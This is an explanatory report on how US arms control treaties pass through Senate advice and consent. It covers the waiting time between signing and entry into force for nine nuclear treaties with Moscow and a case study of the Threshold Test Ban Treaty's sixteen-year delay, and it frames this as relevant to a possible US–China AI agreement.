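# Senate approval of US arms treaties: the wait between signing and entry into force, and whether a US–China AI agreement could avoid it

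## The steps between signing a treaty and being bound by it

Arms control treaties set legal limits on states' weapons. The best-known American ones, with the Soviet Union and later Russia, cover nuclear tests, missiles and warheads. Signing such a treaty does not bind the United States. The Constitution lets the President make treaties only "by and with the Advice and Consent of the Senate", and only if two-thirds of the senators present agree. Several steps therefore lie between signing and entry into force, the date from which the treaty legally binds its parties, and a treaty can stop at any of them. A US–China agreement on artificial intelligence would go through the same steps if the two governments made it as a treaty.

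The Senate gives or withholds its advice and consent to a treaty. If it consents, the President can then ratify the treaty, which is the formal act of binding the country, although newspapers often attribute this step to the Senate. The Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001) notes that the Constitution's treaty clause does not contain the word "ratification". The study divides the wait into four periods: from signing until the President sends the treaty to the Senate, from then until the Senate consents, from consent until the President ratifies, and from ratification until entry into force.

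American lawyers use the word "treaty" more narrowly than international law does. In the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement on how states make and end treaties, the word covers any written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, defines a treaty as an agreement that receives the Senate's consent and that the President ratifies. Arguments about the Senate concern treaties in this narrower sense.

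### From signature to the Senate

The executive branch negotiates and signs the treaty. Neither US nor international law requires the President to do anything more with it after that. The next step is transmittal, in which the Secretary of State writes a detailed analysis and the President sends it to the Senate with the text, any protocols and annexes, and a letter asking for consent. Only the President can transmit a treaty, and there is no deadline. The Congressional Research Service notes that the time between signing and transmittal can be long, for bureaucratic as much as political reasons, and that Presidents have not sent some signed treaties to the Senate at all.

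When the treaty arrives, the Senate majority leader asks all senators to agree to lift an "injunction of secrecy", which dates from when the Senate handled treaties behind closed doors. One senator can object, as Mike Gravel of Alaska did over a tax treaty with Israel in 1980, but the full Senate can lift the injunction by resolution, so an objection does little more than delay the treaty. The treaty then goes to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, which has had sole jurisdiction over treaties since 1816.

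### Committee and floor

The committee's chair, after consulting the senior member of the minority party, normally decides whether to hold hearings and when the committee votes. The committee can report the treaty to the full Senate favorably, unfavorably or without a recommendation. If it declines to act, the treaty stays with the committee and does not go back to the President, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). The executive branch has some influence over these decisions, because the committee asks the State Department to rank its treaty priorities at the start of each Congress and usually gives the ranking great weight. The full Senate can also remove a treaty from the committee, as it did with the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. Most treaties get a hearing within a year or two.

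None of these steps has a time limit. Rule XXX, the Senate's rule on treaties, sets only minimum waits of one day between the committee's report and floor consideration, and another day before the Senate takes up its final resolution (*United States Senate Manual, 112th Congress*).

A bill that has not passed by the end of a two-year Congress dies, but a treaty remains before the Senate. Under Rule XXX, only the proceedings on the treaty end, and the next Congress resumes "as if no proceedings had previously been had thereon". A treaty that had reached the floor therefore returns to the committee, which must report it again. The Genocide Convention sat on the committee's calendar from 1949 to 1986, and the committee had reported it favorably five times before the Senate consented. Because treaties do not expire with the Congress, opponents cannot defeat one by delaying until the Congress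 ends, and supporters cannot use that deadline to force a decision.

Once the committee has reported a treaty, the majority leader decides whether and when to bring it to the floor. Under the full procedure, senators first consider amendments to the treaty's text, though they usually agree to skip this stage. They then consider the resolution of ratification, which is the document the Senate votes on and can attach conditions to. Amendments and conditions need only a simple majority.

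Opponents can prolong the debate. Ending it takes three-fifths of the whole Senate, or 60 votes when there are no vacancies, and up to 30 more hours of consideration can follow. But a treaty with enough support to win the final vote in a full chamber should also have those 60 votes, so a long debate is more likely to delay approval than prevent it. Delay can still matter late in a session. In 1992 Senate leaders feared that a long debate on START I, a treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons, would hold up adjournment, and the Senate voted 87 to 6 to limit debate.

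### The two-thirds vote

A treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the senators present and voting. If all 100 vote, 67 must vote in favor, and 34 can block it. If only 90 vote, 60 are enough, and 31 can block it. In March 1920, the Treaty of Versailles received 49 votes for and 35 against, seven short of the 56 it needed.

Because the Senate counts only the members present, it was able to approve consular agreements with Ireland and the United Kingdom in the early 1950s with two senators in the room. After the bad publicity, it used recorded votes more often. It now schedules the final vote on a major treaty for a time when most senators can attend.

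The two-thirds threshold also affects bargaining well before the vote. A President who is sure of 51 senators still has to win over another 16. The Congressional Research Service observes that these holdouts can extract concessions on the treaty, or on future policy, that reliable supporters cannot.

### What the Senate can do with a treaty

The Senate has five options.

- It can consent to the treaty as written. This is historically the usual outcome, and for routine treaties it can be very quick: on October 21, 1998, the Senate approved 30 treaties with a single vote.
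- It can consent with conditions, which the President must accept in order to ratify.
- It can reject the treaty. The Congressional Research Service, writing in 2001, counted only three definitive rejections after Versailles. A failed vote need not be final, since the treaty stays with the Senate unless senators resolve to send it back. In June 1978 the Senate turned down a tax treaty with the United Kingdom by 49 to 32, reconsidered, and approved it four days later by 82 to 5.
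- It can return the treaty to the President by resolution. In October 2000 it sent back 17 at once, among them SALT II, a US–Soviet arms treaty that it had held since 1979. The President can ask for a treaty back but cannot withdraw it without the Senate's agreement.
- It can do nothing. This is what normally happens to a treaty without enough support, because it spares the negotiators a public defeat.

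Some Senate conditions can delay a treaty much more than others. A reservation changes what the United States takes on, so the other party has to accept it. An understanding states how the Senate reads a provision, and a declaration states a position or policy. Neither is supposed to change the agreement, though the other party may think it does. In the hearings on SALT II, the former Yale law dean Eugene Rostow complained that a reservation has "the same effect as a letter from my mother". The committee responded by sorting its conditions into those it did not need to tell Moscow about, those it did, and those Moscow had to agree to explicitly. Conditions that require explicit agreement reopen the negotiation. In 1875 the Senate amended a naturalization treaty with Turkey, and the Turkish government took fourteen years to accept the amendments. The Senate then added a new understanding,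 and the two countries did not sign a replacement until 1908.

### Ratification and entry into force

After the Senate consents, the treaty returns to the President, who can still refuse to ratify it. As the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026) explains, the President takes the last step in committing the United States, by signing an instrument of ratification. No law requires that signature or sets a date for it. When Presidents wait, it is most often because Congress has not yet passed a law needed to carry out the treaty.

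The other government must also ratify, under its own procedure and on its own schedule, so a treaty can fail at this stage through no action by the United States. A treaty between two countries usually enters into force when they exchange instruments of ratification, or a fixed period afterwards. A treaty among many countries enters into force once the number of countries specified in the text have deposited theirs.

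A 1976 treaty with Mexico on prison sentences shows the sequence when nothing goes wrong. The two governments signed it on November 25, 1976. The Senate consented on July 21, 1977, and the law to carry out the treaty was enacted on October 28. Three days later, the two governments exchanged instruments of ratification.

### What signature alone requires

Signing a treaty creates a limited obligation even before ratification. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party. It does not yet have to carry out the treaty, for example by dismantling missiles or admitting inspectors.

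The American position on Article 18 is awkward because the United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but has never ratified it. President Nixon urged the Senate to consent in a message that opens the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971). The Foreign Relations Committee attached an interpretation that the State Department opposed, and the full Senate never voted. In a statement that appears in the American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014), the State Department says it considers many of the Convention's provisions, though not necessarily all, to be customary international law, which arises from the general practice of states and binds even those outside the Convention. Mulligan cites Stephen Rademaker's 2016 testimony to the Foreign Relations Committee that this was the executive branch's opinion, and that in the Senate's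 opinion the Convention departs from custom in important respects.

The law is also unsettled on how a state gets out of the duty. According to the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, the George W. Bush administration did so for the treaty on the International Criminal Court by renouncing it publicly and writing to the UN Secretary-General. The United States has sent no such letter about the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which it has signed but not ratified. The Trump administration has declared that it will not seek the Senate's consent to that treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats*, and in October 2025 President Trump suggested resuming nuclear tests. The Arms Control Association (2025), which campaigns for the treaty, argues that a test would violate American obligations as a signatory. That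 seems right if the duty still holds, but Article 18 prescribes no form for ending it, and a government could argue that publicly refusing to seek consent was enough.

States that want more than this can agree to apply a treaty provisionally. Rydberg (2024), in *Deciphering Interim Obligations Under Articles 18 and 25 of the Vienna Convention*, treats provisional application under Article 25 as the second of two mechanisms for covering the period before entry into force. The United States and Cuba provisionally applied a maritime boundary treaty signed in December 1977. The Senate never voted on it, and the two governments kept renewing the provisional arrangement, which was still in effect at the end of 1999. In American law, such an arrangement is an executive agreement within a treaty, and it normally has to rest on the President's own powers.

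### Agreements that do not go to the Senate as treaties

An executive agreement is a binding international agreement that the President does not submit to the Senate as a treaty. The main alternatives to a treaty are two kinds of executive agreement and the nonbinding political commitment.

A congressional-executive agreement is one that Congress authorizes beforehand or approves afterwards by an ordinary law. It therefore needs the support of both houses, but not two-thirds of the Senate.

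A sole executive agreement rests only on the President's constitutional powers, such as command of the armed forces. Neither house has to approve it, though the executive branch must report it to Congress.

A political commitment, or nonbinding agreement, is a promise between governments that creates no obligation in international law. Breaking it can still have political consequences.

Treaties are now the exception among binding US agreements. A draft restatement of US foreign relations law on The ALI Adviser, a website of the American Law Institute, cites State Department figures of 702 treaties and 11,698 executive agreements between 1939 and 1989. Most arms control agreements have still been treaties, partly because the Senate insisted and partly because a statute limits the alternatives.

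Only the second of the four waiting periods is spent in the Senate, but the Senate can also cause delay before and after it. A President who can count on only 60 votes may put off sending the treaty to the Senate, and a condition that the Senate attaches may keep the other government bargaining long after the vote. How much of the delay in past arms treaties did the Senate cause, and could a different legal form avoid it?

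## How long each step has taken since 1963

Between 1972 and 2010 the United States signed nine major nuclear arms treaties with the Soviet Union or Russia. Four of them entered into force within thirteen months of signing. A fifth took more than three years, two took more than fourteen years, and two never entered into force. The table gives the dates for all nine, then for three treaties that many countries joined.

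| Treaty | What it limits | Signed | Sent to Senate | Senate vote | In force | Total wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Defenses against long-range missiles | May 26, 1972 | June 13, 1972 | Aug. 3, 1972 (88–2) | Oct. 3, 1972 | 130 days |
| Threshold Test Ban | Underground weapons tests above 150 kilotons | July 3, 1974 | July 29, 1976 | Sept. 25, 1990 (98–0) | Dec. 11, 1990 | 16.4 years |
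| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions | Underground explosions for civil purposes | May 28, 1976 | July 29, 1976 | Sept. 25, 1990 (98–0) | Dec. 11, 1990 | 14.5 years |
| SALT II | Long-range missiles and bombers | June 18, 1979 | June 22, 1979 | None | Never | – |
| INF | Ground-launched missiles of intermediate and shorter range | Dec. 8, 1987 | Jan. 25, 1988 | May 27, 1988 (93–5) | June 1, 1988 | 176 days |
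| START I | Long-range weapons, to 6,000 warheads a side | July 31, 1991 | Nov. 25, 1991 | Oct. 1, 1992 (93–6) | Dec. 5, 1994 | 3.3 years |
| START II | The same, to 3,000–3,500 | Jan. 3, 1993 | Jan. 15, 1993 | Jan. 26, 1996 (87–4) | Never | – |
| Moscow Treaty | The same, to 1,700–2,200 | May 24, 2002 | June 20, 2002 | Mar. 6, 2003 (95–0) | June 1, 2003 | 373 days |
| New START | Long-range warheads and launchers | Apr. 8, 2010 | May 13, 2010 | Dec. 22, 2010 (71–26) | Feb. 5, 2011 | 303 days |
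| *Multilateral:* Limited Test Ban | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Aug. 5, 1963 | Aug. 8, 1963 | Sept. 24, 1963 (80–19) | Oct. 10, 1963 | 66 days |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | All chemical weapons | Jan. 13, 1993 | Nov. 23, 1993 | Apr. 24, 1997 (74–26) | Apr. 29, 1997 | 4.3 years |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | All nuclear test explosions | Sept. 24, 1996 | Sept. 22, 1997 | Oct. 13, 1999 (48–51) | Not in force | – |

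Published dates and vote counts do not always agree. For the 1963 vote, the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Testing and Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) Timeline* gives 80 to 14, but the roll call in the congressional vote database Voteview, *Key Vote 88th Congress > Senate > Vote 133*, gives 80 to 19. The timeline also lists that treaty's entry into force as October 11, a day later than the usual date. The U.S. Department of Defense lists the INF Treaty as "Ratified by the Senate" on May 27, 1988, but that is the date the Senate consented to ratification.

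### The typical wait, with the failures left in

Three of the nine treaties with Moscow (ABM, INF and New START) entered into force within a year of signing. The Moscow Treaty took a year and eight days, and START I took less than five years. The two treaties on underground explosions took longer than that, and the remaining two treaties never entered into force.

The median of the nine treaties, counting the two failures as the slowest, is START I, at 1,223 days, or about three years and four months. Leaving out the failures would make the median the Moscow Treaty, at 373 days, and the process would look more than three times as fast.

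Statisticians call an unfinished wait "censored" because only its minimum length is known. SALT II expired in 1985 (PBS 2010), about six and a half years after it was signed, without entering into force. START II had gone nearly nine and a half years without entering into force when Russia declared in June 2002 that its signature no longer bound it, according to the Arms Control Association's *Brief Chronology of START II*. Treaties are especially prone to unfinished waits because the Senate has no deadline. In three different years between 1937 and 1952, the Senate sent back batches of old treaties, some dating from as early as 1910, according to the procedural manual in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Treaties*.

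A survival curve shows finished and unfinished waits together. It plots the share of treaties still not in force at each point after signing, so with nine treaties it drops by one-ninth whenever one enters into force.

| Time since signing | Treaties not yet in force | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 9 | 100% |
| 6 months | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| 1 year | 6 of 9 | 67% |
| 13 months | 5 of 9 | 56% |
| 5 years | 4 of 9 | 44% |
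| 15 years | 3 of 9 | 33% |
| 17 years | 2 of 9 | 22% |

The table above keeps SALT II and START II in the count permanently because both treaties failed. The Kaplan–Meier method, the standard way to draw such a curve, removes a censored case from the count on the date it was last observed, which is right for a pending treaty that might still enter into force. Removing SALT II in 1985 and START II in 2002 would leave only the two treaties on underground explosions beyond the ten-year mark. Since both of those eventually entered into force, the curve would fall to zero, as if every treaty had done so. The median, START I's three years and four months, is the same under either method because SALT II and START II both failed well after that point.

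The curve falls quickly for thirteen months and is nearly flat after that. Of the five treaties still outstanding at thirteen months, only START I entered into force in the next thirteen years. The median wait of a little over three years is therefore a poor forecast for any single treaty, because only one of the nine took about that long.

Adding the multilateral treaties changes little. Of the twelve treaties, four entered into force within a year of signing, five within thirteen months and seven within five years. Three have not entered into force. The median wait becomes 3.8 years, halfway between the waits for START I and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty is a truly censored case, because it is still pending thirty years after the United States signed it. For multilateral treaties, though, the date of entry into force can be a poor measure of how long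 US approval took. Enough other countries had ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention for it to enter into force on April 29, 1997 whatever the Senate did, and the Senate voted five days before that date.

Other choices about what to count matter more:

- The Senate approved the Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosions treaties together. If they count as one case, the median drops to 2.2 years.
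- On the day they signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, Nixon and Brezhnev also signed a protocol to the ABM Treaty, as the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records. It entered into force in May 1976. Adding it to the nine gives a median of 2.6 years.
- In 1997 the United States and Russia signed agreements on how the ABM Treaty applied to shorter-range defenses and to the Soviet Union's successor states. The Clinton administration never sent them to the Senate, according to Woolf (2006), in *Nuclear Arms Control*. Adding them to the nine as one more failure pushes the median to 8.9 years.

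The median moves so much because START I is the middle case and the treaties ranked next to it are far from it, with the Moscow Treaty at one year and the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty at fourteen and a half. The one-year rate is no more reliable. Even if the nine cases were independent, three out of nine would be consistent with an underlying rate from about 7 to 70 percent.

### Who had the treaty, and for how long

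The total wait divides into four intervals, according to who could move the treaty forward. These differ slightly from the Congressional Research Service's four periods in that they separate the Senate's time in committee from its time on the floor, and combine ratification with entry into force because both depend on the President and the other government. The figures are in days.

| Treaty | Signing to transmittal: President | Transmittal to committee approval: committee chair | Committee approval to vote: Senate leaders and any 34 opponents | Vote to entry into force: President and other party |
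|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 18 | 38 | 13 | 61 |
| Threshold Test Ban | 757 | 5,171 for both Senate stages | – | 77 |
| Peaceful Nuclear Explosions | 62 | 5,171 for both Senate stages | – | 77 |
| SALT II | 4 | 140 | No vote | – |
| INF | 48 | 65 | 58 | 5 |
| START I | 117 | 220 | 91 | 795 |
| START II | 12 | 1,061 | 45 | Never |
| Moscow Treaty | 27 | 230 | 29 | 87 |
| New START | 35 | 126 | 97 | 45 |

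(For the ABM Treaty the committee date is that of its written report. For the others it is the date of the committee's vote.)

Presidents sent eight of the nine treaties to the Senate within four months of signing, and the median was 35 days. Transmittal can be much quicker when the treaty is a priority and the text is simple. Kennedy sent the Limited Test Ban Treaty three days after signing. The U.S. Senate's *Executive Calendar* (1963) shows that the committee reported it on September 3, less than a month later.

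For treaties that received a floor vote and have a separate date for the committee's action, the floor stage always took less than a hundred days. The committee stage took up more of the Senate's time. For the four treaties that entered into force within thirteen months of signing, the two stages together took between 51 days (ABM) and 259 days (Moscow), which was more than half of the total wait in three of the four cases.

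The long waits came at different stages. The Senate had the two treaties on underground explosions for fourteen years, though for much of that time Presidents were seeking better verification or a different treaty. Nearly two-thirds of the wait for START I came after the Senate's vote, while the Soviet Union's successors settled who would keep nuclear weapons. START II spent three years in the Senate and then more than six years awaiting the final exchange with Russia. SALT II was ready for Senate floor debate in under five months but went no further after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

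These columns show who had the treaty, but whoever had it did not always cause the delay. START II is the clearest example. Woolf writes that the Foreign Relations Committee held hearings in March 1993 and then put off further debate until START I entered into force in December 1994. START I was therefore still waiting for the former Soviet republics during about 690 of the 1,061 days in START II's committee column. The committee chair had other reasons for delay after that, but the same holdup abroad accounts for long stretches in both treaties' rows, under different columns.

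The two-thirds rule can also slow a treaty in committee, even though the committee needs only a majority to approve one. According to Yoo's *Rational Treaties*, New START had 59 dependable votes by mid-2010, all from the President's party, and the White House did not know whether it could find the rest. The committee's chair, John Kerry, postponed its vote. The arms control analyst Henry Sokolski told PBS that Kerry wanted more than one Republican in favor and did not yet have them. A guest article for the Council on Foreign Relations then complained that Senate leaders seemed reluctant to give the treaty floor time. The full Senate voted after the November elections, which, according to *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* (2019), gave a few moderate Republicans enough political cover to support the treaty. With 97 senators voting, it needed 65 votes and had six to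 spare. The 2019 article puts the margin at four, which would be right if the treaty had needed 67.

The final vote margin is almost useless as a guide to how long a treaty took. New START had the narrowest approval of the nine treaties but was the third quickest into force. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty passed 98 to 0 after fourteen years in the Senate, and START II passed 87 to 4 after three years. Senate leaders rarely hold a vote they expect to lose, and the delay has already happened by the time they hold one. Of the eleven treaties in the first table that came to a vote, only the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty lost.

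### What the larger studies found

Nine treaties are too few to separate one cause of delay from another, but political scientists have studied larger samples. The most useful study here is *An Opportunity Cost Theory of US Treaty Behavior* (Kelley and Pevehouse, 2015), because it models the President's stage and the Senate's stage separately. It follows 352 multilateral treaties that the United States had signed, year by year from 1967, including those that Presidents never sent to the Senate. Presidents transmitted 320 of them, after 1.8 years on average, and the Senate took another two years on average. The waits varied enormously, with the longest being 43 years for transmittal and 41 for consent. About three-quarters of the signed treaties completed the process.

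Their theory is that treaties compete with domestic bills for the President's attention and the Senate's floor time, so even a treaty with enough votes can be delayed. Oddly, this implies that a President whose party has many seats in Congress should send treaties to the Senate more slowly, because that President can focus on passing domestic bills instead. They tested this with a survival model, which estimates how much each factor lengthens or shortens the wait.

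The prediction held at the President's stage. Transmittal took about 25 percent longer when the share of seats held by the President's party was one standard deviation higher. It was also slower when approval ratings were higher. At the Senate's stage, the party's share of seats had no clear effect by itself. Consent took about 40 percent longer in years without a presidential election, and about 40 percent longer for treaties that needed a new law to carry them out. It took nearly 40 percent longer when the committee chair was one standard deviation more conservative. Both the election calendar and the need for a new law had larger effects when the President's party was strong in Congress, as the theory predicts.

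For an arms treaty, these percentages are a better guide than the years that Kelley and Pevehouse convert them into, such as six extra years for a treaty that needs a new law. They calculated those years for a human rights treaty under a Republican President, and human rights treaties are by far the slowest kind. Forty percent of the 259 days that the Senate spent on the Moscow Treaty is about three and a half months. In their main model, arms control treaties took no longer than environmental ones at either stage, and in one version they moved slightly faster through the Senate.

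Kelley and Pevehouse left bilateral treaties out of their sample because 88 percent of those that Presidents sent to the Senate between 1967 and 2011 were of five routine kinds, such as tax and extradition treaties, which the Senate often approves in bundles. That was sensible for their purpose, but it excludes all nine treaties with Moscow. The election-year pattern seems to hold for those treaties too. The Senate held seven separate votes on them, and four fell in presidential election years (1972, 1988, 1992 and 1996), although only one year in four is a presidential election year. With only seven votes, this could easily be chance.

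An earlier book, Krutz and Peake's *Treaty Politics and the Rise of Executive Agreements* (2009), focused on senators' preferences. Using ideological scores based on voting records, they found that one-third of the Senate, or the committee chair alone, can block a treaty, and that conservative chairs slow consent. They also found that treaties took longer when the President's party was stronger, which puzzled them. They had measured the time before and after a treaty reaches the Senate as a single period. Kelley and Pevehouse modeled the two stages separately, and their results suggest that this delay arises mainly before the treaty reaches the Senate, which is a good reason not to blame senators for the whole wait. Auerswald and Maltzman's 2003 study, often cited alongside these two, examines when the Senate attaches reservations and does not measure delay. It found that conservative senators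 are more likely to add them.

More recent work examines the growing polarization between the parties. *President Obama, the Senate, and the Polarized Politics of Treaty Making* (Peake, Krutz and Hughes, 2012) compares Obama's first three years with earlier presidencies, using regressions on treaty use and delay and a case study of New START. It finds that Obama used treaties far less often than earlier Presidents, although his party controlled the Senate, and attributes this partly to conservative opposition to major treaties. Peake's book *Dysfunctional Diplomacy* extends the data to 1949 through 2020. According to a review by Pop-Lazić (2023), *Consequences of Party Polarisation in the US Congress on US Diplomacy*, the book measures how many treaties Presidents sent to each Senate, how long the committee typically took and which treaties stalled, and finds that multilateral treaties fare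 worst.

Peake also contrasts the Moscow Treaty with New START, two similar treaties on either side of a period of growing polarization. The vote was closer for New START (71 to 26) than for the Moscow Treaty (95 to 0), but New START spent less time in the Senate (223 days, compared with 259). For this pair, polarization made approval less certain but did not make it slower.

### The agreements that never reached the table

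The first table includes only signed treaties, so it would omit any agreement that a President declined to sign because he expected to lose in the Senate. American, British and Soviet negotiators made substantial progress on a comprehensive test ban between 1977 and 1980. According to the Arms Control Association's timeline, the invasion of Afghanistan and opposition from the Pentagon, the Energy Department and Congress helped end the effort. The Senate never received a text, so the episode doesn't count as a delay or a failure.

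Presidents can also sign a treaty but not send it to the Senate, as they did with 32 of Kelley and Pevehouse's 352 treaties. In 1995, when Clinton wanted to send the Convention on the Rights of the Child to the Senate, the committee's chair, Jesse Helms, and 26 cosponsors introduced a resolution urging him not to. Those 27 senators were most of the 34 needed to block it. Both omissions make the remaining treaties look quicker and safer than a randomly chosen agreement would have been.

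A third kind of omission could work in the opposite direction. If Presidents make easy agreements in some other legal form, those left in the treaty record will be unusually hard ones. Scholars disagree about how often this happens. Kelley and Pevehouse say officials usually settle the form at the start of negotiations and do not switch later to improve the odds. Peake and colleagues think the prospect of Senate opposition did influence Obama's choice of form. Both can be right if the President considers likely Senate opposition before talks begin. The IGCC, a University of California institute that studies global conflict, reports that Presidents increasingly choose executive agreements and nonbinding commitments over treaties, which need a Senate supermajority. If so, fewer agreements are becoming treaties, and the kinds that do are changing. New START, the most recent of the nine treaties,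 is already sixteen years old.

All nine treaties were with the Soviet Union or Russia. The first three intervals depend mostly on Washington, so the American record is at least relevant to a treaty with another country. The last interval depends on the partner's politics. For START I it depended on Ukraine, and for START II on the Russian parliament, so the figures in that column are a poor guide to how long Beijing would take.

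## Sixteen years without a vote: the Threshold Test Ban Treaty

By the day counts above, the Senate had the Threshold Test Ban Treaty for 5,171 of the 6,005 days between signing and entry into force, but for most of that time no President was pressing senators to vote. For more than half of the 6,005 days, the President in office would not have ratified the treaty even if the Senate had approved it. The table divides those days by what was delaying the treaty.

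| Period | Days | Who had the treaty | What held it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 3, 1974 – July 29, 1976 | 757 | Nixon, then Ford | Talks on a companion treaty about peaceful explosions |
| July 29, 1976 – Jan. 20, 1977 | 175 | The Senate, under Ford | Doubts about approval, and an election |
| Jan. 20, 1977 – Jan. 20, 1981 | 1,461 | The Senate, under Carter | Talks on banning all tests |
| Jan. 20, 1981 – Jan. 13, 1987 | 2,184 | The Senate, under Reagan | Reagan's demand for better verification |
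| Jan. 13, 1987 – June 1, 1990 | 1,235 | The Senate, under Reagan and Bush | Talks on new verification protocols |
| June 1 – Sept. 25, 1990 | 116 | Bush, then the Senate | Review of the new protocols |
| Sept. 25 – Dec. 11, 1990 | 77 | Bush and Gorbachev | Ratification by both sides |

### Five weeks to negotiate, two years to send

By 1974 the Soviet Union was calling for a ban on all nuclear tests. The United States resisted because it doubted it could verify a ban and worried about whether its weapons would stay reliable without testing. In March, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger and Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko agreed to ban explosions above a certain size, but did not set the size. An American team then flew to Moscow for what Washington called "technical discussions", expecting to stay a few days. Edward Ifft, the team's deputy head, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*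 that the talks lasted five weeks and produced a complete treaty. His Soviet counterpart, Roland Timerbaev, recalls about three weeks of talks in an article for the PIR Center, a Russian research institute.

The negotiators left the yield limit blank in the text. Timerbaev heard from one of Kissinger's former deputies that the American military had wanted 600 kilotons and that Kissinger and Gromyko had settled on 200. At the summit Nixon asked for 150. Gromyko objected that the Americans had already agreed to 200, and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told him to sit down and listen. The two sides agreed on 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The limit was still a real constraint, since by Timerbaev's count the Soviet Union had carried out 18 tests above that level between 1969 and 1973, and the United States seven.

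The Soviet Union was also using nuclear explosives for civil engineering, such as putting out oil-well fires and creating underground storage, and it hoped to dig canals with them. These explosives are essentially the same as weapons, so exempting them would have left an easy way around the limit. Late one night, with the summit approaching, Ifft, a colleague and Timerbaev agreed to recommend a separate treaty to cover them. The two Americans took the idea to their ambassador that night, and he approved it.

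According to the Federation of American Scientists' history *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, the executive branch held the treaty back until negotiators had finished its companion, the Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, which took from October 1974 to May 1976. The companion treaty applied the 150-kiloton limit to every explosion away from the weapons test sites. It allowed groups of explosions totaling up to 1,500 kilotons and let the other side send observers to the large ones. The first 757 days of delay, before the treaty reached the Senate, therefore came from a gap that both governments had knowingly left in it. If Nixon had sent the treaty to the Senate without its companion, senators would have had good reason to ask about the gap.

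Ford sent both treaties to the Senate on July 29, 1976, with an unusual understanding. Weapon designers could not predict yields exactly, so the two governments had agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations. This was technically sensible but politically awkward, because senators had to approve a limit that both governments expected to exceed occasionally by accident.

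### How seismologists estimate a yield

The treaty relied on seismometers outside the country doing the testing. An underground explosion sends waves through the earth, much as a small earthquake does. Seismologists measure the magnitude of those waves and convert it into a yield with a formula of this kind:

$$m = a + b \log_{10} Y$$

Here *m* is the magnitude and *Y* is the yield in kilotons. The constant *b* describes how fast the magnitude rises with yield, and *a* describes how strong a signal a given yield produces at a particular site. Solving for the yield gives

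$$Y = 10^{(m-a)/b}$$

Because *m* and *a* are in the exponent, small errors in either cause large errors in the estimated yield. If *b* is 0.75, a typical value, an error of 0.1 in magnitude changes the estimate by 36 percent, and an error of 0.3 changes it by a factor of 2.5.

Such errors were hard to avoid. The strength of the signal depends on the type of rock around the explosion, how much water it holds, the deeper layers underneath and the path to seismometers that may be thousands of kilometers away. If these together make the estimate uncertain by a factor of two, a test estimated at 150 kilotons could have been anywhere from 75 to 300. The scientists could say which yields were more likely, but they could not tell whether a test near the limit had exceeded it.

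Averaging over many stations and tests reduces random errors, but not the error from a wrong value of *a*, which shifts every estimate for a site in the same direction. The main Soviet test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, was in hard rock, which absorbed less of the blast than the softer rock in Nevada. The same explosion therefore produced a stronger signal there, and an analyst who used the Nevada constants would overestimate the yield. If *a* was 0.3 higher at Semipalatinsk than in Nevada, for example, a legal 150-kiloton test would have looked like one of about 375 kilotons.

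American and British seismologists disagreed for years about how to correct for this. The British method compensated better for the difference in rock and gave lower yields, and Ifft says that experts eventually accepted it as more accurate. In the meantime, the higher American estimates led to charges of cheating, most often through leaks to conservative newspaper columnists. Ifft writes that the White House knew about the uncertainty but was not prepared for the criticism. Government scientists could not refute the charges because the same data could support a yield either above or below the limit.

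The conservative Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) cited Soviet violations in its case against the treaty. The US government's own arms control agency also made the charge, saying in March 1986 that the Soviets had "likely violated" the limit, according to the Los Angeles Times' *New A-Test Proposal Sent to Gorbachev*. By 1990 the government had lowered its estimates. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) ruled out any major violation. It concluded that the pattern of Soviet testing fitted either full compliance or a few slight breaches, and that the military reason for slight breaches was doubtful.

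The original treaty included a remedy for the rock problem. Each side was to give the other the true yields of two explosions in every geologically distinct part of its test sites, as close to 150 kilotons as possible and never below 15. A seismologist who knows the yield and has measured the magnitude can work out *a* for that site. But the two governments were to exchange this information only when they exchanged instruments of ratification. Doubts about Soviet yields held up ratification, which kept the Americans from getting the data that would have reduced those doubts.

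Timerbaev says the two sides had agreed that they could show each other the data earlier by mutual consent, but they evidently did not do so. The data might not have satisfied skeptics anyway. If Moscow had reported a falsely low yield for a calibration explosion, every later test at that site would have looked smaller than it was. Anyone who already suspected cheating would have wanted Americans to measure the yield themselves.

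### Carter wants a different treaty, Reagan wants better terms

The Foreign Relations Committee held hearings on the two treaties in 1977, but the Senate did not vote. By then Carter had opened talks with the Soviet Union and Britain on banning all tests. A complete ban would have made the 150-kiloton limit redundant, so the administration had little reason to push for it, and from 1979 it also had to get SALT II through the Senate. Few others backed the treaty. According to Ifft, supporters of testing feared it would lead to a complete ban, and arms control advocates feared it would delay one.

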